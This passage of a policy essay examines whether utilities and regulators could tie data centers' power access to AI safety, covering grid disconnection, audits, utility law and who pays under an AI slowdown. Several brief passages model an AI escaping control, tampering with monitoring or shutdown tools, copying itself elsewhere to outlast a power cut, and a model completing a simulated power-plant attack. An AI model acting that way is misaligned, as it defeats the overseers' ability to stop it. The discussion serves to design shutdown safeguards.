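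This is good evidence that a regulator can make an AI company agree in advance to leave the grid, but weaker evidence that a regulator could stop an AI system, because a data center that leaves the grid can keep running on its own generators. The ordinary Texas rule lets data centers do this. The wider Crusoe site will also have 933 MW of gas turbines that aren't connected to the grid.

An operator could save its model even at a site with no generators. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it to another site over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 13 minutes, less than half the notice that Crusoe gets. Cutting the power would also do little more than pause a training run, because developers regularly save their progress. A 260 MW site full of Blackwell chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 11 days, so a one-day blackout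 would delay the end of the run to about day 12.

### One governor's letter

Texas also offers the best evidence that companies will disclose information to get power. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's main grid and halted approvals until it was finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Some data centers had failed to answer an earlier survey about their water and power use. Abbott wanted to know who owned and controlled each project, who was funding it, where its power would come from, and how much water it would use. Companies that didn't answer could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

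The audit covers 250 to 300 projects with a total demand of about 200 GW (ABC13 Houston, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026). Within a week, a growing group of operators, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, had committed to the governor's standards (Patel, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*, 2026). BloombergNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of projects and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). In August, ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026).

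Companies that could ignore a survey responded quickly once their connections depended on it. Abbott asked about ownership, which an AI agency would also want to know. He could also have asked which AI models each site would train or run, though Texas could not easily have checked the answers. The episode is also a warning about how an official could abuse this power. White & Case points out that the letter didn't change any law or policy, yet it stopped ERCOT from moving on to the next stage of its connection studies.

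### Adding AI safety to the conditions

Advocates of a broader AI safety condition mainly worry about catastrophes, such as an AI system that escapes its developers' control or a group that uses one to seize power. In 2026 some of them proposed attaching requirements to a data center's electricity supply at every stage of the center's life.

Before a very large site could connect, its owner would disclose who controls it, who its main computing customers are, whether it will train or run the most advanced models, and how it can be shut down. Outside auditors would check the answers. An AI or cybersecurity agency could approve the site, so the utility wouldn't have to judge the AI. Utilities already wait for a similar approval from an electrical inspector before they turn on the power in a new building. A site that met the requirements might connect sooner or keep its power longer in a shortage.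 A site that refused might get a smaller connection or none.

The owner would have to report major changes after opening, such as new chips, new customers or a much more capable model. In a declared emergency, the government could order the utility to cut off a site's electricity. The advocates want strict limits on this emergency authority. An expert agency would first have to certify that the site was probably contributing to the danger, the order would expire after a fixed time, and someone independent would review it.

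Planning for such an emergency could be useful even if no emergency happened. To decide what it could safely switch off, a data center would have to separate work that can wait, such as most training runs, from work that can't, such as running a hospital's records system. The government would then have a rough description of what each site does, which electricity records don't currently include.

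The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a narrower proposal in the spring of 2026. It asked FERC to offer faster connections to data centers that accept interruptible service and secure the systems through which they affect the grid (IFP 2026). Software can stop or restart thousands of AI chips in a fraction of a second, whereas an aluminum smelter can't change its power use instantly. Someone who hacked that software could switch gigawatts of demand on and off.

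IFP thought AI was making this kind of attack easier. It cited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in a simulated attack on a power plant's cooling tower. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

To get the faster connection, a data center would have to separate its power controls from its office network and its AI computing, restrict suppliers' remote access, guard its substation, and report any hack that might affect its power use. An outside party would confirm all this before the power came on and at intervals afterward. Data centers in the ordinary queue wouldn't have to do any of it until NERC wrote binding standards, which IFP didn't expect to take effect before 2028.

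FERC's June orders adopted only the part about interruptible service. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would impose its own solutions if grid operators didn't fix their rules (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). The orders still fell short of what the Trump administration had asked for (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). The standards that NERC drafted over the summer leave out cybersecurity.

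IFP's plan would protect the grid from a hijacked data center but not the public from a dangerous model, since a developer could meet every requirement and still train any model it liked. Others also support offering better access to power in return for meeting conditions. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* proposes faster or larger connections for data centers that sign enforceable plans to cut their demand, with live measurements so that the grid operator can check compliance. Its author, Arushi Sharma Frank, has an interest in the idea because she advises Emerald AI, which works on making data centers' power use flexible. Still, the Texas commission's Crusoe order suggests that developers will accept such terms.

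### Conditions in Québec, Ireland and Singapore

Other governments have already rationed power or sites among data centers, and Québec did so according to what the computers were for. In 2018, cryptocurrency miners drawn by cheap hydropower requested far more electricity than the province could supply. Québec's energy regulator created a separate class for customers that use at least 50 kilowatts of computing for blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, and reserved 300 megawatts for new customers in that class. These customers must cut their use to 5 percent of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A customer that claims another use can face different connection charges if Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, finds within five years that it is mining cryptocurrency.

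Few miners took up the offer, and in late 2022 Hydro-Québec asked to withdraw about 270 MW of the 300 MW so that other customers could use it. The rules still show that a utility can classify customers by what they compute and punish false declarations. But mining is an easy case, because most bitcoin miners use specialized machines that can't do anything else and that an inspector can recognize on sight. AI is harder to check because the same Nvidia chips can train a dangerous model, answer schoolchildren's questions or forecast the weather.

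Ireland's conditions for connecting data centers to the grid concern energy. Data centers there use more than a fifth of the country's electricity. In 2021 the regulator told grid companies to consider whether an applicant would build outside congested areas, bring its own generation, or cut its use on request. New connections around Dublin almost stopped, and some developers applied to the gas network to generate their own power. A policy from December 2025 lets large new data centers connect if they provide generation or storage to match their demand and meet most of their yearly use with new renewable power.

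Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and later made companies compete for limited capacity. In 2023 it chose four proposals, totaling about 80 MW, based on their energy efficiency and value to the economy. A second round offers at least 200 MW, with more available for projects that use new kinds of green energy. Rather than wait, many companies built in the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor, which had very few data centers in 2021 and became one of Asia's largest markets within about four years.

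In both countries, the government got the kind of data center it wanted but lost some control over the rest. An AI safety condition would probably have a similar effect, and any developers that especially wanted to avoid inspection would be among those that left.

### The January 2025 order on federal sites

The United States briefly attached AI conditions to data center sites on federal land. On January 14, 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal land for very large AI data centers and lease it to private developers. Developers would have to bring enough new clean power to match their demand and pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they needed. They would also have to meet security standards to protect AI models from theft and cooperate with government research on the national security risks of models trained on the sites.

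President Trump rescinded the order on July 23, 2025, before any company had built a data center under it. His replacement order kept the offer of federal land and promised faster permits but dropped the AI safety conditions. A day later, the Energy Department named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

So nobody knows whether companies would have accepted the conditions. They probably would have accepted some, since the largest American labs were already voluntarily letting government researchers test their models. The order also relied on a power that utilities don't have. The government owned the land, and landowners can usually choose their tenants and set lease terms.

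### What electricity law allows

A utility with a legal monopoly generally has to serve anyone in its territory who pays and follows reasonable rules. Those rules normally concern the service itself, for example by requiring deposits, safe wiring and engineering studies. A requirement to pass an AI safety test would be harder to defend, because the model running in a data center doesn't usually affect the cost or safety of delivering electricity there.

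Utilities have sometimes cut off customers for what they did with the service. California's commission once required phone companies to disconnect a customer if police said they had reasonable cause to believe the customer was using the phone illegally, often for bookmaking. The state supreme court struck the rule down in *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966) because customers lost their service without an impartial check. A later version required a magistrate to agree first, and the court upheld it in 1979. The later rule is a promising model for cutting power to a dangerous AI system, but it only enforced existing laws, such as the ban on bookmaking. Most of what advocates fear from an AI lab is not currently illegal until it causes harm.

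Federal law and most state laws also bar undue discrimination between customers. A utility can treat two customers differently if it can point to a relevant difference, such as cost or risk. In 2020 a federal court upheld a higher rate that a public utility in Grant County, Washington, charged cryptocurrency miners and other "evolving industries," which the utility considered a greater financial risk. A utility could use the same reasoning to set stricter technical rules for AI training sites because of their sudden power swings. But it would have trouble justifying different treatment for two training sites that use power in the same way just because one is training a more dangerous model.

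FERC is particularly strict about discrimination. In October 2026 it rejected PJM's plan to curtail large loads that hadn't brought new generation, partly because the plan appeared discriminatory, according to Howland. A distinction based on AI safety would be harder to defend than PJM's, which was based on electricity supply, FERC's own subject.

The requirement that rates be "just and reasonable" doesn't give FERC much authority over AI safety either. In the 1970s, civil rights groups asked FERC's predecessor, the Federal Power Commission, to ban employment discrimination by the companies it regulated. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the commission's duty to protect the public interest didn't allow it to pursue every worthy public goal. It could keep the costs of illegal discrimination out of customers' rates, but it couldn't ban the discrimination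 itself. By the same reasoning, FERC could probably stop a utility from charging customers for losses from an AI accident, but it couldn't require AI companies to prevent one.

NERC has more room because its reliability standards can cover cyberattacks and apply to users of the high-voltage grid as well as its owners. IFP's security conditions therefore fit the law fairly well. But the standards have to protect the grid, so they could include a rule about hijacked cooling systems or power controls but not a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

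The federal government also has an emergency power that it might be able to use against an AI system attacking the grid. If the president declares a grid security emergency, a 2015 law lets the energy secretary order the grid's owners, operators and users to take emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. The secretary could probably have a utility disconnect the data center running the AI system, but the law wouldn't apply if the system were attacking hospitals instead.

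State commissions have the broadest authority. Gocke (2024), writing in the *Yale Law Journal* about climate policy, notes that they historically had nearly complete power over their states' energy systems, and that federal law still leaves much of the sector to them. Many must decide whether a new power plant serves the "public convenience and necessity," a standard vague enough to cover several public aims. But a commission has only the powers its legislature gives it, and a court would probably find AI safety too far from the purpose of utility law. A settlement might avoid this problem. A company that wants a plant approved quickly could promise to report on its AI work, and the commission could then enforce the promise without having to prove that it had the authority to require it.

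| Condition on a data center | Does US electricity law already allow it? |
|---|---|
| Disclose owners, size and backup generators | Yes, in some states |
| Cut power use in a grid emergency | Yes, as in Texas |
| Secure the controls that affect the grid | Probably, through NERC |
| Declare whether the site trains AI models | Partly, if grid planners need to know |
| Pass an AI safety test before connecting | Almost certainly not |
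| Shut down because a model is dangerous | Only if it threatens the grid |

Making power depend on a model's safety would therefore take a new law. A state legislature could pass one like Idaho's, barring very large sites from getting power until an AI agency has certified them. Congress could do the same nationwide and include sites that aren't on the grid.

But a legislature willing to do that could regulate the AI developer directly, which would be simpler and would cover developers that rent computing in someone else's building. The power connection would then mainly be a means of enforcement. It could still be useful, because a company can delay paying a fine for years while it appeals, but it can't open a grid-powered data center until the utility turns on the power.

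### Could the commissions do the job?

Utility commissions employ engineers, lawyers and accountants, few of whom know much about AI. *Beyond Algorithms*, Castaneda's University of Florida paper on how AI is changing utility regulators' work, starts by explaining what AI is. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) thinks commissions are poorly prepared even for their new duties over data centers' costs, because they are used to waiting for utilities to act.

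Advocates answer that an AI agency would judge the models and the commission would only check for the agency's approval. That is a good division of labor, but no US agency yet has the job of certifying AI models as safe. If a state adopted the condition before one did, its commission would have to accept the developer's own assurances or make judgments it isn't qualified to make.

Commissions also hear far more from tech companies than from anyone concerned about AI safety. *Tech lobby muscles into utility regulatory thicket* (Tomich, 2025) describes the logos of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on signs, booths and lanyards at the utility regulators' annual meeting in November 2024. Utilities would be unlikely to support safety conditions, since they earn more when data centers connect. Louisiana's commissioners wouldn't make Meta hand over the evidence for its own power forecast, and they would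 be even less likely to demand its plans for AI models.

CSMaP encourages AI policy specialists to take part in commission cases, which are usually open to the public. It acknowledges that bad websites, confusing names and obscure rules make these cases hard to follow. Better participation could improve decisions about where and how companies build data centers, but it wouldn't give a commission legal powers that it lacks.

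States also compete for data centers. Martin and Peskoe found that technology companies have repeatedly told regulators they might invest elsewhere if rates were unfavorable. Texas did soften its connection rules. A state that required safety tests would risk losing investment, while most of the benefit would go to people in other states and countries, because a dangerous model can cause harm far from where it was trained.

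Developers' threat to leave a state is less convincing when power is scarce everywhere. BloombergNEF's upper estimate of the cost of the Texas delay works out to about $300 million per GW, or $150 million for a 500 MW site. An audit that didn't delay the connection would cost far less, even at a few million dollars. Developers would therefore probably accept conditions that only added paperwork, but resist any that delayed them by months. States would have more leverage if they acted together, although the Texas audit suggests that one state with a long waiting list can do a lot alone.

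### Leaving the grid or the country

A condition on grid connections gives developers another reason to build off-grid sites like Amazon's in West Texas. IFP warns that slow connections already push developers toward private power or other countries. IFP's plan limits the risk by offering a faster connection in return for security, so a developer that declines is no worse off. The AI safety advocates' plan would more often take something away, which makes leaving more attractive.

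Governments could extend the condition to private plants. New York did something similar in 2022, when it stopped issuing new air permits for two years to fossil fuel power plants that supplied certain kinds of cryptocurrency mining on site. The state could justify this by the mining's emissions, and that type of computing was easy to identify. Using an air permit to enforce an AI safety test would raise the same legal problem as using an electricity rate, because legislators wrote the permit laws to control pollution.

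An American law couldn't regulate a data center in another country, though the United States can limit which chips the owner buys. Johor's growth shows how quickly companies will build across a border when land and power are available. But a government can accept some data centers moving abroad if the ones it most needs to monitor stay. The largest American labs have strong reasons to keep their most advanced training at home, including the location of their staff, worries about theft, and government contracts.

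### The case for an imperfect safeguard

Advocates of putting conditions on electricity access concede most of these objections. They argue for defense in depth, meaning several imperfect safeguards that fail for different reasons. A developer might hide a training run from its cloud provider or use smuggled chips, but the run would still need hundreds of megawatts.

This argument is weaker if the same developers would evade every safeguard. Suppose chip sales records miss 20 percent of very large computing sites and electricity records miss 30 percent. If the two gaps are unrelated, a government using both would miss only 6 percent. If every site missing from the chip records is also missing from the electricity records, it would still miss 20 percent, because the electricity records would add nothing.

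For American companies, the gaps are probably largely unrelated, because these companies leave the grid mainly to save time and Nvidia would still know how many chips it had sold them. For a hostile government or a criminal group, the gaps would overlap much more, since anyone able to smuggle a hundred thousand chips could probably also arrange a private gas plant in a friendly country.

The advocates also argue that physical controls could help if an AI system were resisting its developers. Such a system might tamper with monitoring software or the tools engineers use to shut it down, but it would still depend on breakers, fuel deliveries and people who could refuse to restart the machines. These obstacles might delay it long enough for someone to notice. This is a reason to install and test manual shutdown controls, whoever supplies the power. It is a weaker reason to involve the utility,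 because a system that had copied itself to another site would no longer need the first one.

Each added safeguard also creates risks. A list of which companies train which models, held by dozens of utilities, would be an attractive target for spies. Officials with the authority to order emergency shutdowns might be tempted to use it to silence a news site or punish a company, and many data centers host ordinary websites alongside AI models. Having a judge review each order before a utility acts on it, as in the California phone cases, would partly address this. But a model could be copied in 13 minutes, so even a one-hour review would come too late in the emergencies advocates fear most.

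## What would a slowdown in AI do to these commitments?

If a government limited how much computing AI companies could do, or a company paused on its own, the utilities building for them could lose much of the demand they expected. Utilities wrote their contracts with hurricanes and bankruptcies in mind, so who would pay after an AI pause has to be inferred from those clauses.

### How payment rules already affect AI companies

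A minimum bill reduces how much a data center saves by idling its chips. Under Evergy's *Large Load Power Service* (2025), a Kansas tariff for sites of 75 MW or more, a data center that reserves 500 MW and uses 85 percent of it on average would pay about $129 million a year in demand charges and $32 million for energy. Fuel would add about $93 million if it cost 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the owner switched everything off for a year, it would still owe 80 percent of the demand charges, or $103 million, and would save about $150 million of a $255 million bill.

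But the chips cost far more than the power. The site could hold about 240,000 Blackwell chips. If each costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, and lasts five years, the chips lose about $1.9 billion in value each year whether they run or not. The minimum bill is about a twentieth of that loss. Running an H100 costs roughly 5 cents an hour in energy and fuel, or 10 cents with demand charges. H100 rents have fallen 70 to 90 percent since 2023, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026), but are still many times either figure. An owner would therefore want to keep its chips busy even without a minimum bill.

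Collateral probably affects AI companies more, because it helps determine who can build. The Kansas site would need about $207 million. A company with a credit rating of at least A- and plenty of cash could cut that to $83 million and cover it with a guarantee, which ties up no money. A startup with neither would need the full amount in cash or a bank's letter of credit. Florida Power & Light is stricter, requiring security worth five years of its charge for new power plants, or ten years if the customer's rating is below BBB (FPL 2026). For 500 MW, the present value is about $290 million for five years or $490 million for ten.

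Evergy also accepts a guarantee from a tenant, which favors sites that serve companies such as Google and Microsoft. If computing becomes concentrated among such companies, a government overseeing AI would have fewer companies to watch, but each would have more political influence.

Waiting for power also slows AI, but no AI regulator sets the pace. The wait limits how many chips companies can turn on, regardless of how they plan to use them, and it favors companies that already have a connection. For example, a lab with plenty of power can train a risky model while a hospital system waits years to open an ordinary data center.

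### Proposals that could cause a slowdown

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. They opposed data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Governors or governors-elect in nine states support a pause on new data centers or have already imposed one. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes safeguards.

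Most of the local opponents object to data centers, citing electricity bills, water use and pollution. Other proposals would limit the AI itself. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline of AI safety legislation on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Neither proposal has become law.

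Some support for limits comes from the industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

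### Would less AI progress mean less electricity?

A lab that stops training its next model can use the same chips to answer customers' questions. If it rents its chips, the cloud company can rent them to someone else, perhaps a competitor. The site's electricity use would barely change in either case. A legal limit on capabilities might also have little effect on electricity use at first, though it could reduce later demand if companies had ordered power hoping that better models would attract more users.

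A cap on total computing would threaten utilities more directly than a moratorium on new data centers, because it would leave chips idle. A moratorium would let existing data centers keep running, and would probably make them more valuable by limiting competition. The losses from a moratorium would come from unfinished sites and the equipment that utilities had ordered for them.

The table infers what each kind of slowdown would cost the owner of a site, mainly from the Florida and Kansas terms.

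| Slowdown | Effect on electricity use | What the site's owner would probably owe |
|---|---|---|
| One lab pauses training | Little, if the chips find other work | Its usual bill |
| Legal limit on capability growth | Little at first, perhaps less growth later | Its usual bill |
| Legal cap on total computing | Chips sit idle | A minimum bill, or an exit fee if it leaves |
| Moratorium on new sites | Unfinished sites never open | In Florida, what the utility has spent under the contract |
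| Order to disconnect a site | Drops to zero | In Florida, an exit fee if either side ends the contract after a year |

### Does a government order excuse payment?

A force majeure clause excuses a party that can't meet its obligations because of an event beyond its control. A change-in-law clause sets out what happens if new rules affect the contract. Either could determine whether a data center still owes its minimum bill during a government-ordered slowdown.

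FPL's standard agreement for large customers lists government action as a possible force majeure event. But a customer can't claim force majeure because of economic hardship, lost markets, or an inability to use its power "for any particular purpose." A federal cap on AI training would be a government action that prevents the customer from using power for a particular purpose. FPL would probably win a dispute over such a cap, because the exclusions apply even to events that otherwise meet the definition of force majeure, and a company that has to switch off its chips can still pay its bill.

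Even if the customer won, it might not avoid payment for long. If force majeure lasts more than 365 days, either side can end the agreement, and the customer then owes an exit fee equal to the present value of the remaining charges for new power plants. At FPL's price of $11.67 per kilowatt per month and a 7.5 percent discount rate, a 500 MW site would owe about $630 million if the agreement ended after five years. The dispute would therefore mainly be over the minimum bill for the first year of force majeure, about $131 million. The exit fee also applies if the government's order prevents FPL from supplying the site, so the customer could owe hundreds of millions of dollars for power that FPL isn't allowed to deliver.

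The agreement's change-in-law clause wouldn't help the developer much either. If a new law makes part of the agreement invalid or impossible to perform, the two sides must negotiate a replacement as close as possible to the original. Under the agreement, any new rate that Florida's utility commission approves also applies to existing customers.

Evergy's Kansas tariff has no force majeure or change-in-law clause, and it bars side agreements that would change its terms. If the owner of the 500 MW site closed it with seven years left on the contract and gave three years' notice, it would owe the remaining minimum bills, about $724 million. If it gave no notice, it would owe another $620 million, which is two monthly minimum bills for each month of notice it didn't give. Keeping the account open and leaving the chips idle would cost no more than closing with full notice, and the owner could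 restart later.

New limits on AI could easily take effect before a developer's notice period ends. If the SAFE AI Act's limits took effect 18 months after it passed, a developer that gave notice the day it passed and left when the limits began would be 18 months short of the required notice, which would cost it about $310 million in Kansas. Some government limits come without warning, as in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, because of a security concern. LawAI, a legal research group, objected that the government had to improvise with legal powers not designed for advanced AI.

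Pennsylvania's model tariff leaves more room for argument. A customer owes minimum charges even if it "chooses to curtail, reduce, suspend, or terminate service," according to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff for Large Load Customers* (2026). That covers a lab's voluntary pause, but a developer could argue that obeying a federal order isn't a choice. Maryland's failed 2025 bill avoided this problem by requiring payment after any curtailment or suspension, according to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's survey. Utilities and states could write similar language into their tariffs to prevent the dispute.

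AI labs could face larger claims under their computing contracts. OpenAI has agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave, on top of its $300 billion commitment to Oracle. Quinn Emanuel expects disputes over take-or-pay contracts if such customers pull back. A government cap would add another point of dispute.

### Why a deliberate slowdown could cost households more

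If one data center never comes, its utility may be able to sell the power elsewhere. American Electric Power's utilities in Indiana, West Virginia and Kentucky acquired 750 MW of generating capacity for data centers that never came, and EUCI, which runs training courses for the power industry, reports that the utilities are trying to sell it into PJM's market. At the July 2026 auction price, the 750 MW would earn about $89 million a year. If a nationwide cap on computing pushed the price back to its 2024–25 level, that would fall to about $8 million.

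A moratorium could also keep guarantees from taking effect. At the data center in Barker, New York, Google's promise to back Fluidstack's lease applies only after construction finishes and the lease begins. If the site is more than 180 days late, Fluidstack can end its leases, and Google may never owe anything. A utility counting on the landlord's rent to pay the power bill would lose that support.

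The utility would then have a strong case for charging its other customers, because it would be hard to call the utility imprudent for failing to predict a new AI law. When states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, many let utilities recover stranded costs through a surcharge on customers' bills. After an AI law, utilities would probably ask for the same treatment, and households would pay whatever the data centers' contracts didn't cover.

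### Do strong contracts make restraint easier?

If a cap on AI would leave households paying for idle power plants, governors, utilities and consumer advocates would have a reason to oppose it. In Louisiana, for example, Entergy plans to spend $12.9 billion on gas plants for Meta, and a federal limit that led Meta to leave early could raise electricity bills across the state. Strong guarantees and exit fees would shift more of that cost to Meta and give Louisiana's politicians less reason to defend the company's growth.

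Some campaigners already want protections for ratepayers as well as authority to cut data centers' power. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that states shield customers from inflated demand forecasts and that cities keep the right to shut off a data center's power during emergencies such as heat waves. A city could use that right more freely if the outage didn't shift costs to residents.

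The opposing argument is that long contracts give AI companies a large fixed cost, which they would have to keep paying during a pause. A lab that could stop paying for power when it stopped using it might accept a pause more readily than one with 15 years of minimum bills ahead. The problem could be worst for a heavily indebted company like CoreWeave, because even a modest power bill could push it into default if its income stopped. The power contract also lasts much longer than the chips, so the owner has a reason to refill an old building with new chips.

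This argument is fairly weak for the richest companies because the minimum bill is small compared with the cost of chips. In the Kansas example, chips cost about $1.9 billion a year and the minimum bill is $103 million. Removing the minimum bill would barely change a lab's reasons for opposing a cap, but it would make other customers responsible for the $103 million. Strong contracts therefore probably make restraint easier overall, though they give companies that borrow heavily to rent out chips more reason to fight it.

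Researchers could check this by following the debate over the SAFE AI Act. The case for strong contracts would gain support if officials in states with weak protections, such as Mississippi, cited the cost of idle plants more often than officials in states with strict tariffs, such as Ohio. The comparison would have to account for party and how much each state expects to gain from data centers. The opposing argument would gain support if AI companies with long power contracts lobbied harder against limits than similar companies that rent computing by the month, or if they cited minimum bills and exit fees as reasons to keep training.

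A third sign would be companies asking state commissions to excuse them from their contracts. Kansas's commission can change any provision of Evergy's tariff, so a developer affected by a federal cap could ask for a lower minimum bill. If the commission agreed, other customers could end up paying for the slowdown.
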